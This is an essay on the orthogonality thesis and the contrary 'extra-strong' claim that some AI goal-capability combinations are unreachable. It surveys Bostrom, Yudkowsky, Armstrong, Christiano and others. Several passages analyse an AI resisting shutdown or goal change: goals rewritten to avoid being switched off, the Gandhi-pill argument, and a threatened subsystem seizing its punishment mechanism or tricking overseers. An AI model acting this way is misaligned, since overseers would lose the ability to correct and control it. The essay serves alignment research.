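# The Extra-Strong Orthogonality Thesis: Are Some Combinations of AI Goals and Capabilities Out of Reach?

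## What the thesis says, and four meanings of "achievable"

According to the orthogonality thesis, an artificial agent with almost any degree of intelligence could have almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and writers on the risks of advanced AI have relied on it ever since.

The orthogonality thesis implies that a machine better at physics and biology than any human scientist could want nothing but paperclips, and do science only because it leads to more of them. It also implies that an equally brilliant machine could be reliably kind to people. Capability here means how well a system can achieve goals or complete tasks, whatever those goals are. The "extra-strong orthogonality thesis" is the contrary suggestion that goals and capabilities constrain each other, so that some combinations are out of reach. Someone who holds the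 extra-strong thesis might doubt that the paperclip scientist is possible, or the kind one, or some other combination.

The dispute is about final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake. Nobody expects instrumental goals, which an agent wants because they serve another goal, to vary freely. The survey *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists self-preservation and the acquisition of resources among the instrumental goals that agents with quite different final goals would share. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, compare this with guessing what a stranger wants. We may have no idea what the stranger cares about, but we can safely guess that they want health and wealth, because these help with nearly everything. Such shared behaviour is therefore no evidence against the thesis. It also makes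 final goals hard to infer from behaviour, since the paperclip scientist and the kind one might spend years on the same experiments.

### Bostrom's statement and the exceptions he allows

Bostrom wrote that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He then restated this more cautiously. In the second version, almost every pairing of the two "could in principle" exist, and the words "more or less" qualify both the intelligence and the goal. His examples of such goals are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi for ever, and making as many paperclips as possible.

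Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which doesn't include wisdom or good sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still plan flawlessly around his indifference and would then count as highly intelligent. A critic who builds decent values into the meaning of "intelligence" is using the word in a different sense, and has not shown that any machine Bostrom describes is impossible.

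Bostrom allows some exceptions. Complicated motives take up memory, so a very unintelligent system might have no room for them. An agent may count as having a goal only if the goal steers its decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. Finally, a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom calls these constraints weak. Cannon (2015) replies in *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis* that the constraints on intelligent purpose are arguably quite strong, and the thesis correspondingly weak. But the constraints Bostrom lists rule out little. Limits on memory and processing restrict which goals simple systems can have, and the goal of being stupid is one peculiar goal among a great many. None of these constraints rules out a brilliant machine whose goal is to make paperclips. In the discussion of *beliefs are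 chosen to serve goals*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, one contributor declared the thesis refuted because some goals do not fit into a model of the world that is too simple. That objection is very close to the memory exception Bostrom included in the paper that introduced the thesis.

In a footnote to the same paper, Bostrom says that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, but that this does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal, even for people who know how to build the intelligence.

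### Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, splits the thesis in two in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum. He asks the reader to imagine aliens who pay a fortune for every paperclip that humanity makes. People would have no special trouble responding. They would ask how many paperclips a given plan would produce and how to search for a plan that produces a lot of them, which are ordinary factual questions. The weak form is the claim that, since the problem is tractable, the space of possible designs includes an agent that works on it unpaid because it wants paperclips.

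Under the strong form, this agent also need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient. Let U be any rule that scores outcomes, such as the number of paperclips in existence. For an agent that wants high U for its own sake, the only difficulty in its thinking is working out which policies lead to high U. Yudkowsky says that such an agent can raise U at least as well as a superintelligent version of you could if you were paid to do it.

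The comparison excludes goals that no one could achieve. No payment would help anyone make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, so an agent's failure at that goal isn't evidence for or against orthogonality. Yudkowsky also excludes goals that require the agent to think in a particular way, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips.

Yudkowsky says what would prove the strong form false. Suppose an agent could keep wanting paperclips only if a blind spot kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and that blind spot made it less intelligent than a superintelligence paid to make them. Wanting paperclips would then make the agent less intelligent in a way that being paid to make them would not, and the strong form would fail. He would also count it against orthogonality if agents with most goals had special trouble making sure they keep those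 goals, rather than treat that trouble as part of the difficulty of the task.

*Orthogonality*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the thesis more recently and a little more cautiously. It says that pursuing a goal for its own sake is in principle "almost never that much harder" than pursuing it as a means to something else. This wording allows for exceptions and small increases in difficulty, while the earlier page allowed no added difficulty.

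Both forms are claims about the whole space of designs. Either is true of a given goal if one suitable agent could exist, however many other designs cannot hold that goal. Yudkowsky's example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose mathematics lets it care only about its sensory input, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily rework it to care about making large diamonds in the outside world. He does not regard this as a counterexample, because some other architecture might care about diamonds. So a discovery about one kind of system, even the dominant kind, cannot refute either form without an argument that other kinds would share the limitation.

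Different authors use "weak" and "strong" to mean different things. Miller and colleagues use them to distinguish claims about environments. In their weak version, for almost any pairing of intelligence and final goal, there is some environment in which the pairing can exist. In their strong version, almost any pairing can exist in every environment. They offer counterexamples only to the strong version.

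### What the extra-strong claim adds

"Extra-strong orthogonality thesis" is not a standard label, and it is slightly misleading because it sounds like an addition to Yudkowsky's strong form but conflicts with it. Someone who holds the extra-strong thesis agrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, but disagrees about how many combinations of goals and capabilities remain achievable. If some goals always make an agent less capable, the strong form is false. The boldest version claims that no agent of any design could have certain combinations, which would make the weak form false as well.

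The extra-strong thesis has to exclude a sizeable class of combinations, or at least some that people have reason to care about, because Bostrom's "more or less" already allows for a few odd exceptions, such as the mind that wants to be stupid. It also has to be weaker than what Yudkowsky calls inevitablism, the belief that every AI will end up with the same goals whatever its builders do. One of his two examples is the belief that any AI will come to pursue only its own survival. The other is that any AI told to make paperclips will think it over, reject the goal as stupid and come to value all sapient life.

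Olle Häggström, a mathematician and one of Miller's co-authors, treats the goal of a self-revising AI as a point that moves through a space of possible goals. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he asks where that point can come to rest. If orthogonality holds, the goal can settle in most places. If there is one true morality and every superintelligence finds and adopts it, the goal can settle in only one. Häggström also considers the wide range between these cases, where the goal could settle in more than one place but not in most, an observation he credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong. Designers would then have less freedom than under orthogonality, but they would still have a choice. Their main task would be to find out which resting places are desirable and to start the AI close enough to one that it settles there.

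The extra-strong thesis fits this middle case, and so does *obliqueness*, Jessica Taylor's view that goals neither vary independently of intelligence nor converge to a single point as it grows. The middle case isn't reassuring by itself, because the excluded combinations might just as well include the kind scientist as the paperclip scientist.

### Four tests for a combination

According to Taylor, Bostrom's sentence is ambiguous mainly because of the words "could in principle". An agent might exist in the mathematical sense for every combination of intelligence level and goal, even if some combinations are far more natural and likely than others. "Achievable" is ambiguous in the same way, and has at least four meanings that people confuse.

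| Meaning | Question about a goal and a level of capability | What widespread failure would contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Could an agent of any design, with any amount of computing power, have both? | The weak form, and with it the strong form |
| Efficient | Could such an agent get as much capability from its resources as the best agent of any design? | The strong form |
| Reachable | Could people obtain such an agent by a development method, such as training, that they could carry out? | Neither form |
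| Stable | Would the agent keep the goal once it could examine and change itself? | The strong form, if the trouble lies in preserving the goal |

Few people dispute that the paperclip scientist is possible. Even *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 LessWrong essay that attacks the usual picture of such machines, fully concedes that a genius paperclip maximizer exists somewhere among the possible minds. The arguments for possibility are strong, and most of the interesting disagreement is about other questions.

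It is easy to show that a combination of goal and capability is possible, partly because it can be possible without being efficient. Imagine that the paperclip scientist could exist but needed ten times as much hardware as a rival with some other goal to make the same discoveries. That might hardly matter in a world with plenty of spare hardware, but if the two competed for chips and electricity, the rival would probably win, and the most capable system in existence would never be one that pursued paperclips. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend), has raised doubts about orthogonality that concern this kind of efficiency.

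Even if a paperclip scientist would be fully efficient, people might have no way to make one. Developers today train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to improve its score. The network's goals are a by-product of this training rather than something developers write in. The supplement page *Orthogonality* grants that any such method makes some preferences easier to instil than others, and the orthogonality thesis does not specify which. Bostrom expected in 2012 that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to give to an AI than human-like values. The supplement page, by contrast, holds that the only preferences gradient descent makes disproportionately easy to instil are complex, weird and unintended. If that is right, current training is unlikely to produce a machine that wants exactly paperclips and nothing else, for much the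 same reason that it is unlikely to produce one with exactly the intended human values.

Stability is a separate matter, because an AI that is possible, and that somebody has built, may still not keep its goals. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants only paperclips. When it reaches human level, it realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would see that it has no reason to keep the promise once it is safe. So it rewrites its own goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. This serves its old goal, since it will make more paperclips if it stays switched on.

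The story works only if the AI expects to gain by the standard of its old goal, cares how others treat it, and has goals that those others can at least partly see. Bostrom had already noted that agents might change their goals to make believable commitments. An AI far more powerful than everything around it would have no such reason to change its goals, and Miller and colleagues accept the orthogonality thesis in full for that situation. Whether a combination is stable can therefore depend on the other agents around an AI as well as on its design.

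An agent that is efficient, reachable or stable must also be possible, but none of those three properties implies another. Training might produce an agent whose goals later drift, and an agent without rivals might forever keep a goal that makes it less efficient. The third row of the table is the awkward one for the extra-strong thesis. If training can never produce some combination of goals and capabilities, that combination is out of reach in the sense that matters most to anyone building AI systems, yet Bostrom and Yudkowsky could accept the finding without changing their claims.

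### From "possible" to "likely"

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses AI safety advocates in that community of confusing these meanings by sliding from a claim they can defend to stronger ones. The defensible claim is that almost any motive could in theory go with high intelligence, so AI will not necessarily be friendly. A stronger claim is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI. The strongest is that intelligence and motives have almost nothing to do with each other, so friendly AI is extremely unlikely. According to the essay, arguments for the first claim have virtually no bearing on the other two.

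The essayist partly blames the vocabulary. To many statisticians, "orthogonal" means uncorrelated, but intelligence could predict goals very well even if every pairing of the two were possible. The essayist also criticizes Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence*, a paper aimed at philosophers who assume that a sufficiently smart AI would work out the right morality. Armstrong writes that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on final goals. He probably meant that few pairings are impossible, but a reader could easily think he meant that all pairings are about equally likely.

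It is unclear how common this mistake is. In one informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The polls are very weak evidence because they drew only 29 answers in total and the result reversed with the wording. The essayist puts the share of readers in the community who hold the stronger view somewhere between 20 and 80 percent.

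One commenter answered that the orthogonality thesis is only the modest claim, and that experts who think alignment is hard rely on further arguments, such as the one about shared instrumental goals. Another pointed to an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan in which Yudkowsky put orthogonality first in his case. Defenders replied that it was one premise among several. The definitions are not at fault, since Bostrom's footnote and Yudkowsky's page both state the thesis's limit clearly. But the complaint is right that we cannot infer from an agent being possible how often engineers would arrive at it. As the first commenter remarked, engineers do not pick at random from all possible designs.

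*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes a similar charge about stability. It accepts the paperclip maximizer as an illustration that intelligence does not guarantee human values, but objects that the example also assumes, without argument, that so crude a goal would survive as the machine reflects on itself and improves. Critics of orthogonality can make the reverse mistake by treating evidence that training does not produce paperclip maximizers as evidence that none could exist.

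## The case that any goal can go with any level of capability

The oldest argument that any goal can go with any level of capability appeals to the number of possible minds. Human beings all have a cerebral cortex, a cerebellum and a thalamus, and together they fill a tiny part of the space of possible minds. The word "AI" covers everything outside that part, so AIs need not all want the same things. Yudkowsky points out that if it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and a claim that no mind has a certain property has that many chances to be false.

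The argument from the large number of possible minds supports only the possibility of a mind with a given goal, and only weakly, because the same argument works for any property. Yudkowsky applies it to the belief that 2 + 2 = 5. With so many minds, perhaps one of them does believe this, but we would still expect that mind to be feeble, damaged in other ways, or very unlikely to arise. Someone who finds a final desire for paperclips as bizarre as false arithmetic can say the same about the paperclip maximizer. The number of minds is a good reason to stop assuming that every mind must want to have fun, but showing more than that requires arguments about goals in particular.

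### Hume, and science without curiosity

The philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. He held that no "ought" follows from facts alone. For example, you can see through the window that it is sunny, but to conclude that you ought to go outside, you need a further premise, such as that sunshine is good for you. The orthogonality thesis requires only the weaker claim that a mind can settle many factual questions without settling any question of value.

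Yudkowsky offers two ways to apply this to the paperclip maximizer. In the simpler one, the machine ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain, and uses this ranking where humans would use "better" and "worse". Its beliefs about physics can be as good as anyone's because they do not depend on the ranking. But if human values are better justified than the machine's, shouldn't something so intelligent notice?

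On the deeper reading, the machine only answers factual questions about which actions lead to how many paperclips, so it has no rival view about value. If it takes a person apart for their atoms, it does so because it has calculated that this leads to more paperclips, not because it has judged human life worthless. It chooses new code for itself by the same test, so it never considers whether paperclips are worth having. This reading is compatible with moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. The machine might predict perfectly what people will say about ethics without acting on what they say.

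Yudkowsky acknowledges that Hume's distinction leaves a gap. A mind with limited time has to rank which experiments to run and which questions to think about. A machine that ranked everything by paperclips might seem likely to choose badly. With no interest in electromagnetism for its own sake, it might study only paperclips and fail to discover radio, while a more curious rival succeeded.

Yudkowsky answers that the critic is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the machine does. If studying electromagnetism for a few years would lead to more paperclips, a machine that estimates consequences at least as well as the critic will study it, even if it does not value knowledge for its own sake.

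Unlike the argument from the number of minds, this one bears on efficiency. But it makes a large assumption, that the machine can judge what research is worth. Nobody can predict what most research will find, and built-in curiosity might guide the machine with far less computation than calculating the research's value would take. If so, a machine without curiosity would still be possible, but it could be somewhat less efficient.

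Some critics reject the separation of facts from values altogether. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes that intelligence and values are absolutely separate. In organisms, perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs. This is a reasonable account of how animals became intelligent, and it might even show that evolution could never produce a paperclip maximizer. But orthogonality is a claim about all designs, including those that engineers can build and evolution could not.

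### Gandhi and the murder pill

Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He refuses because he can foresee that he would commit murders, which would be terrible by his current values. Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse to rewrite itself to care about sapient life, because its future self would make fewer paperclips. If this argument works, most goals are stable because an agent that has them will try to keep them. The exceptions are special cases, such as an AI that softens its goals so that its programmers will not switch it off.

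Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that when an agent gives up a goal, the failure to achieve it comes only after the agent has stopped having that goal. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and they do not predict that AIs will give up their goals. They claim only that an agent that gave up its goal would not be making a mistake about means and ends.

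A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* adapted one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, but the job takes two days, and she will lose the desire overnight unless she presses a button that preserves it. The critic argues that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is rejecting a step she needs to take to make it blue.

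The critic is right if wanting the wall to be blue means wanting it blue tomorrow even if one's wants have changed by then, but not every agent has to want things that way. Suppose a machine can make 10 paperclips a day for 100 days, and can switch its goal to cakes after the first day. If it scores the whole future by its present goal, keeping the goal is worth 1,000 paperclips and switching is worth 10, so it keeps the goal. If it cares only about today, it gets 10 paperclips either way and has no reason to prefer either option. If it scores each day by the goal it will have on that day, it has a reason to switch to the easiest goal it can find.

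Commenters in the same discussion drew similar distinctions, and one cited a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that an agent resists changes to its goal if it uses that goal to evaluate the future. So the Gandhi argument holds for agents built in this particular way. That is nearly enough to defend orthogonality, since such an agent could protect a goal of making paperclips as easily as a goal of promoting peace. Whether any training method produces such agents is a separate question.

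### A planner with a free slot for its goal

The arguments so far describe agents without saying how to build one. A constructive argument gives the design. The simplest version is a planner in four steps:

1. List the policies the agent could follow. A policy, written π, is a complete plan for how to act.
2. Use a model of the world to predict what each policy would lead to. Write P(o | π) for the probability of outcome o if the agent follows policy π.
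3. Give each policy a score. Multiply the probability of each outcome by its utility U(o), a number that measures how much the agent wants that outcome, and add up the results: score(π) = Σ P(o | π) × U(o).
4. Follow the policy with the highest score.

The planner uses the goal, U, only at step 3, as a set of numbers to multiply by. The list of policies and the predictions do not depend on U, and the final step only compares totals. We can therefore replace U with any other function that assigns a number to every outcome and leave the rest of the planner unchanged. With 1,000 policies and 1,000 outcomes, the planner does a million multiplications whether the numbers stand for paperclips or lives saved. Whatever U is, the planner finds a policy that, according to its model of the world, does at least as well by U as any other on the list.

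For example, a machine might run a workshop for two days. It can make paperclips or splints for broken bones, and it can spend the first day trying to improve its tools, with a 50% chance of success.

| Policy | Prediction of the world model | Expected paperclips | Expected splints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips on both days | 200 paperclips | 200 | 0 |
| Make splints on both days | 100 splints | 0 | 100 |
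| Improve the tools, then make paperclips | 600 or 100 paperclips, equally likely | 350 | 0 |
| Improve the tools, then make splints | 300 or 50 splints, equally likely | 0 | 175 |

If U counts paperclips, the planner chooses the third policy, with a score of 350. If U counts splints, it chooses the fourth, with a score of 175. In both cases the planner makes the same predictions and spends the first day on research, although U gives no score for research.

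Other goals lead to different behaviour on the first day. Suppose U is the number of paperclips, capped at 150. Making paperclips on both days scores 150. Improving the tools first scores 125, the average of 150 and 100, so this planner makes paperclips on both days. It forecasts as well as the other planners, but better tools are less useful for its goal.

*General purpose intelligence* calls the orthogonality thesis trivially true for a planner like this, because its programmers can substitute whatever utility function they like. Armstrong adds that many agents are not built this way, including neural networks, evolved programs and human beings. Even in a planner like this, U has to be something the machine can compute, and it has to refer to outcomes that the world model describes, which becomes a problem if the model's basic concepts change.

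The construction shows that such an agent is possible given enough computing power, but a real environment would require an impractical amount. An agent with 10 options at each of 100 steps has 10^100 sequences of actions to consider, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any practical agent has to take shortcuts, and the four steps don't guarantee that the shortcuts will work equally well for every U.

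### AIXI and what it leaves unproved

The planner above starts with a correct model of its world, but real agents have to learn one. Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, treated intelligence as the maximization of some utility function and observed that the problem is formally solved if the agent knows its environment. His model AIXI deals with the case where the agent does not. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its program, so an environment that takes 10 more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. AIXI then picks the policy with the highest expected total reward across all of them. No computer could run AIXI, because the calculation never finishes.

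AIXI also accepts a narrower range of goals than the planner does because its goals, like those of its variant AIXI-tl, can concern only its sensory input. Armstrong overlooked this in the 2012 draft of *General purpose intelligence*, where he wrote that methods like AIXI work for whatever utility function one plugs in. A commenter corrected him, and the published paper instead pairs any measurable goal with a reward signal. An AIXI that received a reward for each paperclip would pursue the reward itself, and would stop making paperclips if it found a way to feed itself the signal directly.

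More recent mathematics allows a wider range of goals. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's total reward with any continuous utility function over the agent's history, the full record of its actions and observations. "Continuous" here means roughly that events far enough in the future make very little difference to the total utility. They prove that a best policy exists for every such function. Because these functions depend only on the agent's history, they still cannot directly represent a goal about paperclips the agent never observes.

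They also show that without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t earns 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9, and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99. Pressing one step later always earns more, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing, so no policy is best. This restricts the possible goals even with unlimited computing power. It gives the extra-strong thesis little support, though, because an agent could wait until step 1,000 and earn 0.999, which is close enough to perfect for most purposes.

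*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) weakens Armstrong's claim that AIXI is the theoretically best agent of its kind. It shows that AIXI's behaviour depends heavily on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. Some languages make AIXI misbehave drastically, and it never overcomes its initial bias because it does not explore enough. Changing the language can lower its score on one standard measure of intelligence almost to the minimum, so it is now less clear that AIXI is an example of very high intelligence. But the problem comes from what the agent expects of the world, and the result gives no reason to think that it affects agents who want paperclips more than agents with nobler goals.

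The larger gap is between AIXI and any agent that could exist. AIXI is bigger than its environment and sits outside it, whereas a real agent is a small part of the world it tries to predict. In a discussion under Yudkowsky's page, Christiano said that the only robust argument for orthogonality is that agents with unlimited computing power are probably orthogonal. He thought even that was a bit dicey, and noted that it has no bearing on efficiency.

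Yudkowsky anticipates this objection on his page and shifts the burden of proof to those who raise it. We already have formulas for unlimited agents with any goal, and nobody knows of a reason why the formula for a happiness maximizer should have a practical version while the formula for a paperclip maximizer does not. This is a good answer to someone who thinks every AI will end up valuing sapient life, but a weaker one to defenders of the extra-strong thesis, who need only claim that practical versions work less well for some goals than for others. Nobody has built the practical versions yet, so the lack of a known reason is only weak evidence against such a difference.

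### Agents that can trust their successors

The simplest formulas also describe agents that cannot modify themselves, so they leave another objection unanswered. Any goal may be possible for an agent that never examines itself, but self-examination might push every agent towards a particular goal, and agents capable of it might have a large advantage over the rest.

Researchers have studied this using "tiling" agents, which approve a successor only if they can trust it to pursue the same goal, so that each version repeats the pattern of the one before, like tiles on a floor. Part of the difficulty is logical. If an agent relies on mathematical proof and its successor reasons in the same way, then to prove the successor's reasoning sound, the agent would have to prove its own reasoning sound. But Gödel showed that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

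Yudkowsky reports that by early 2017 this work had produced designs for agents that can cope with uncertainty about mathematics and reason about themselves without changing their preferences. None of these designs restricted the choice of utility function. So self-examination does not force an idealized agent to adopt a particular goal, which supports goal stability more strongly than the story about Gandhi does.

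These designs still take an enormous amount of computing time, which grows roughly as a double exponential in the size of the statements they consider. If the time were exactly 2^(2^n), a statement of size 5 would take about 4 billion steps and one of size 6 about 18 billion billion. Yudkowsky argues that someone who expects all AIs to value sapient life must believe that researchers can speed up these designs when the goal is to value sapient life, but not when it is to make paperclips. That person may also have to keep revising the claim as faster designs appear.

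### Armstrong's paper and the price of denial

Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* is the fullest article-length defence of the thesis. Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. Like Bostrom, he makes exceptions for the wish to be less intelligent and for goals too complicated for the agent to handle. An agent could not function as an intelligent being if its goal took five planets' worth of material to write down, or if it needed twenty years to check what its goal was. He therefore defends a restricted thesis, that high-intelligence agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's intelligence.

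To get from AIXI to agents that could exist in our world, Armstrong imagines giving a goal G to a super-agent with AIXI's impossible resources and asking it to design a real-world machine that will achieve G. It would design the most effective machine it could, and that machine would be the agent we were looking for. It doesn't matter that the designer is impossible, so long as the design is not. Someone who denies the thesis must therefore believe that for some goal G:

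1. No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail if it tried to design one.
3. A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI.
4. A well-resourced human society that was highly motivated to achieve G itself could not do so.
5. No alien society could do so either.
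6. No pattern of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, could produce a highly efficient intelligence that follows G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and thinks the fourth contradicts everything we know about human nature. But the list is less damaging than it looks because, as he says, the later claims follow from the first. They illustrate its strength but add no independent difficulties. Someone who thinks that wanting paperclips is in some hidden way as self-defeating as wanting to be stupid will accept all seven. The super-agent argument is also incomplete. It shows that there is a best possible machine for goal G, which establishes possibility but not efficiency, because that machine might still be worse at most things than the best machine for some other goal.

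The fourth claim raises a subtler problem. People will do nearly anything if paid or threatened, but they do it as a means to something else, and the dispute is about final goals. Armstrong responds by imagining a person with a gun to their head who works hard at whatever the gunman demands, and then combining the two into one machine. The part that plays the gunman can be quite stupid, since it only has to measure progress towards G and punish the other part when progress is poor. The machine as a whole then pursues G, although its clever part cares only about survival. It counts as having goal G by Armstrong's informal test, on which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. The arrangement is fragile, however, because the cleverer the threatened part becomes, the more likely it is to find a way to take control of the punishment.

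Armstrong also uses simpler methods to extend the range of goals a human-level AI could have. He argues that we could give such an AI any goal a human has ever had, and humans have included saints, serial killers and people who eat parts of themselves. We could then use rewards to push those goals to further extremes, or combine two agents into one with a compromise goal. Another possibility is an "anti-agent", whose only aim is to frustrate someone else's plans, even after that person is dead.

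Armstrong describes two ways the thesis might fail for superhuman AI. Under "convergence", every superintelligence that humans design ends up with one of a small set of goals. Under "incompleteness", there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have. Incompleteness is very close to the extra-strong thesis, understood as a claim about what people can reach. Armstrong thinks convergence is very unlikely, partly because designers who saw it coming would do everything they could to prevent it. He concedes that his argument is weaker against incompleteness, and that it is more plausible that some types of goals are possible in theory but unreachable.

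His best argument against both uses Oracles, superintelligent AIs that accurately answer questions about the world. If we could build an Oracle, we could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI would ask what each possible action would lead to and take the one that best achieved G. This system has the same structure as the planner, with the Oracle as its world model and the human-level AI supplying U. Anyone who thinks G is out of reach must therefore think that we cannot build Oracles, or cannot put their predictions to new uses. That position is hard to defend, because every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its own actions anyway. One weakness of the combined system is that a human-level AI might never think to ask about the best plans, and an Oracle that proposed plans of its own would be doing more than answering questions.

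Armstrong also argues that anyone who denies the thesis must expect a superintelligence to trick its overseers every time, however careful they are, and every other method of controlling its goals to fail. He does not claim to have proved the thesis for agents that people could build. For those agents, he makes the weaker claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on final goals. He conceded more in his 2012 draft, predicting that by the eve of the first real AIs the thesis would have "pretty much collapsed" in practice. People could still in theory build an AI with any goal, but they would know enough about the actual methods to expect particular goals, either the intended ones or specific mistakes.

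### Would the same arguments prove too much?

Geraschenko (2016), in a comment on Yudkowsky's page, asked whether these arguments would also prove that arbitrarily powerful agents can have circular preferences. An agent has circular preferences if, for example, it prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. If it starts with coffee, it will pay a little each time to swap coffee for tea, tea for juice, and juice for coffee. It then has the drink it started with and less money, and it will make the same trades again. Few people think that such an agent could be very powerful, yet among 2^1,000,000 minds there must be many with circular preferences.

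Defenders of orthogonality had told Geraschenko that circular preferences do not count as goals. He thought this made the thesis slippery. If "goals" means any goals our current understanding of intelligence doesn't rule out, we should expect to discover more restrictions, and the thesis is probably false. If it means any goals powerful agents can have, the thesis is true by definition and uninformative. He added that the vastness of the space of minds doesn't settle the matter, because there are infinitely many integers and yet none has two different prime factorizations.

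Yudkowsky replied that the argument from the number of minds was never meant to be sufficient on its own. Its purpose is to stop people from habitually asking what AIs will want, and the later arguments, beginning with Gandhi's pill, do not apply equally well to circular preferences. He also doubted that the example of circular preferences mattered, because excluding agents that have them still leaves a friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer possible, which is all his other arguments about AI require.

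The planner supports the first part of this reply. To give it circular preferences, we would need numbers such that U(tea) is greater than U(coffee), U(coffee) is greater than U(juice), and U(juice) is greater than U(tea). No such numbers exist, so we can't give the planner circular preferences, though we can give it the goal of making paperclips. Similarly, as Yudkowsky observes, nobody has an otherwise effective design that lets us freely set what 2 + 2 equals. The comparison with beliefs also fails for the Gandhi argument. A mind that thinks the sky is green has good reason to check with a sensor and change its view, but no sensor reading would lead a paperclip maximizer to expect more paperclips from ceasing to want them.

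Geraschenko was not satisfied, and part of his answer is still correct. The story about Gandhi shows that an agent will try to keep its goals, but not that it can become arbitrarily powerful while keeping them. An agent with circular preferences might defend them just as stubbornly and stay weak as a result. The planner shows that the goal of making paperclips differs from circular preferences in this respect when computing power is unlimited. Geraschenko expected there to be theorems showing that enough cognitive power restricts an agent's goals. He did not offer one, and a theorem that ruled out the paperclip goal would have to rely on something the planner ignores, such as the limits on an agent's time and memory.

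## The case that some goals cost capability

Limits on time and memory might make some goals more computationally demanding without making any goal impossible. That would be enough to refute the strong form of the orthogonality thesis.

Christiano (2015) raised this possibility in the comments on Yudkowsky's page, then on the reference site Arbital. Some readers, including Yudkowsky, had recorded a 99% probability that the thesis was true. Christiano called that figure "clearly crazy" if the thesis is supposed to cover efficiency.

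### How efficient is efficient enough?

Christiano asked whether the thesis is meant to cover a very crude search that succeeds only because it has an enormous computer. He thought it shouldn't, since any physical system probably has limited resources. If a paperclip maximizer always needs twice as much computing power as its best rival to perform equally well, it cannot reach the highest levels of capability, because it cannot match a rival that is using every resource within reach. Bostrom's phrase "more or less any level of intelligence" might allow for this exception, but Christiano thought Bostrom meant to exclude only low levels.

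Yudkowsky proposed that orthogonality is true if a paperclip maximizer could exist that is, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about 100% as technologically sophisticated. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, asymptotic equivalence, in which the agent's efficiency approaches 100% as the agent becomes more sophisticated.

The two standards can give different results. Suppose an agent uses a billion operations per second to stay faithful to its goal, whatever its size. At 10 billion operations per second in total, it is 90% efficient and fails Yudkowsky's test. At a trillion, it is 99.9% efficient, and it meets Christiano's standard because the fraction lost keeps shrinking as the agent grows. An agent that uses 4% of its resources this way at every size always passes Yudkowsky's test but never meets Christiano's standard.

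Christiano preferred the strict standard because he thought it easy to argue sloppily that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective. Aiming for full equivalence guards against that mistake. The two men disagreed less under a looser standard. If 50% efficiency were enough, Christiano would have called the thesis "very likely", though still not 99% certain. He added that the thesis has to hold for every goal, not just paperclips, and he thought human values were much more likely than paperclips to be the exception.

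### Three ways a goal could be expensive

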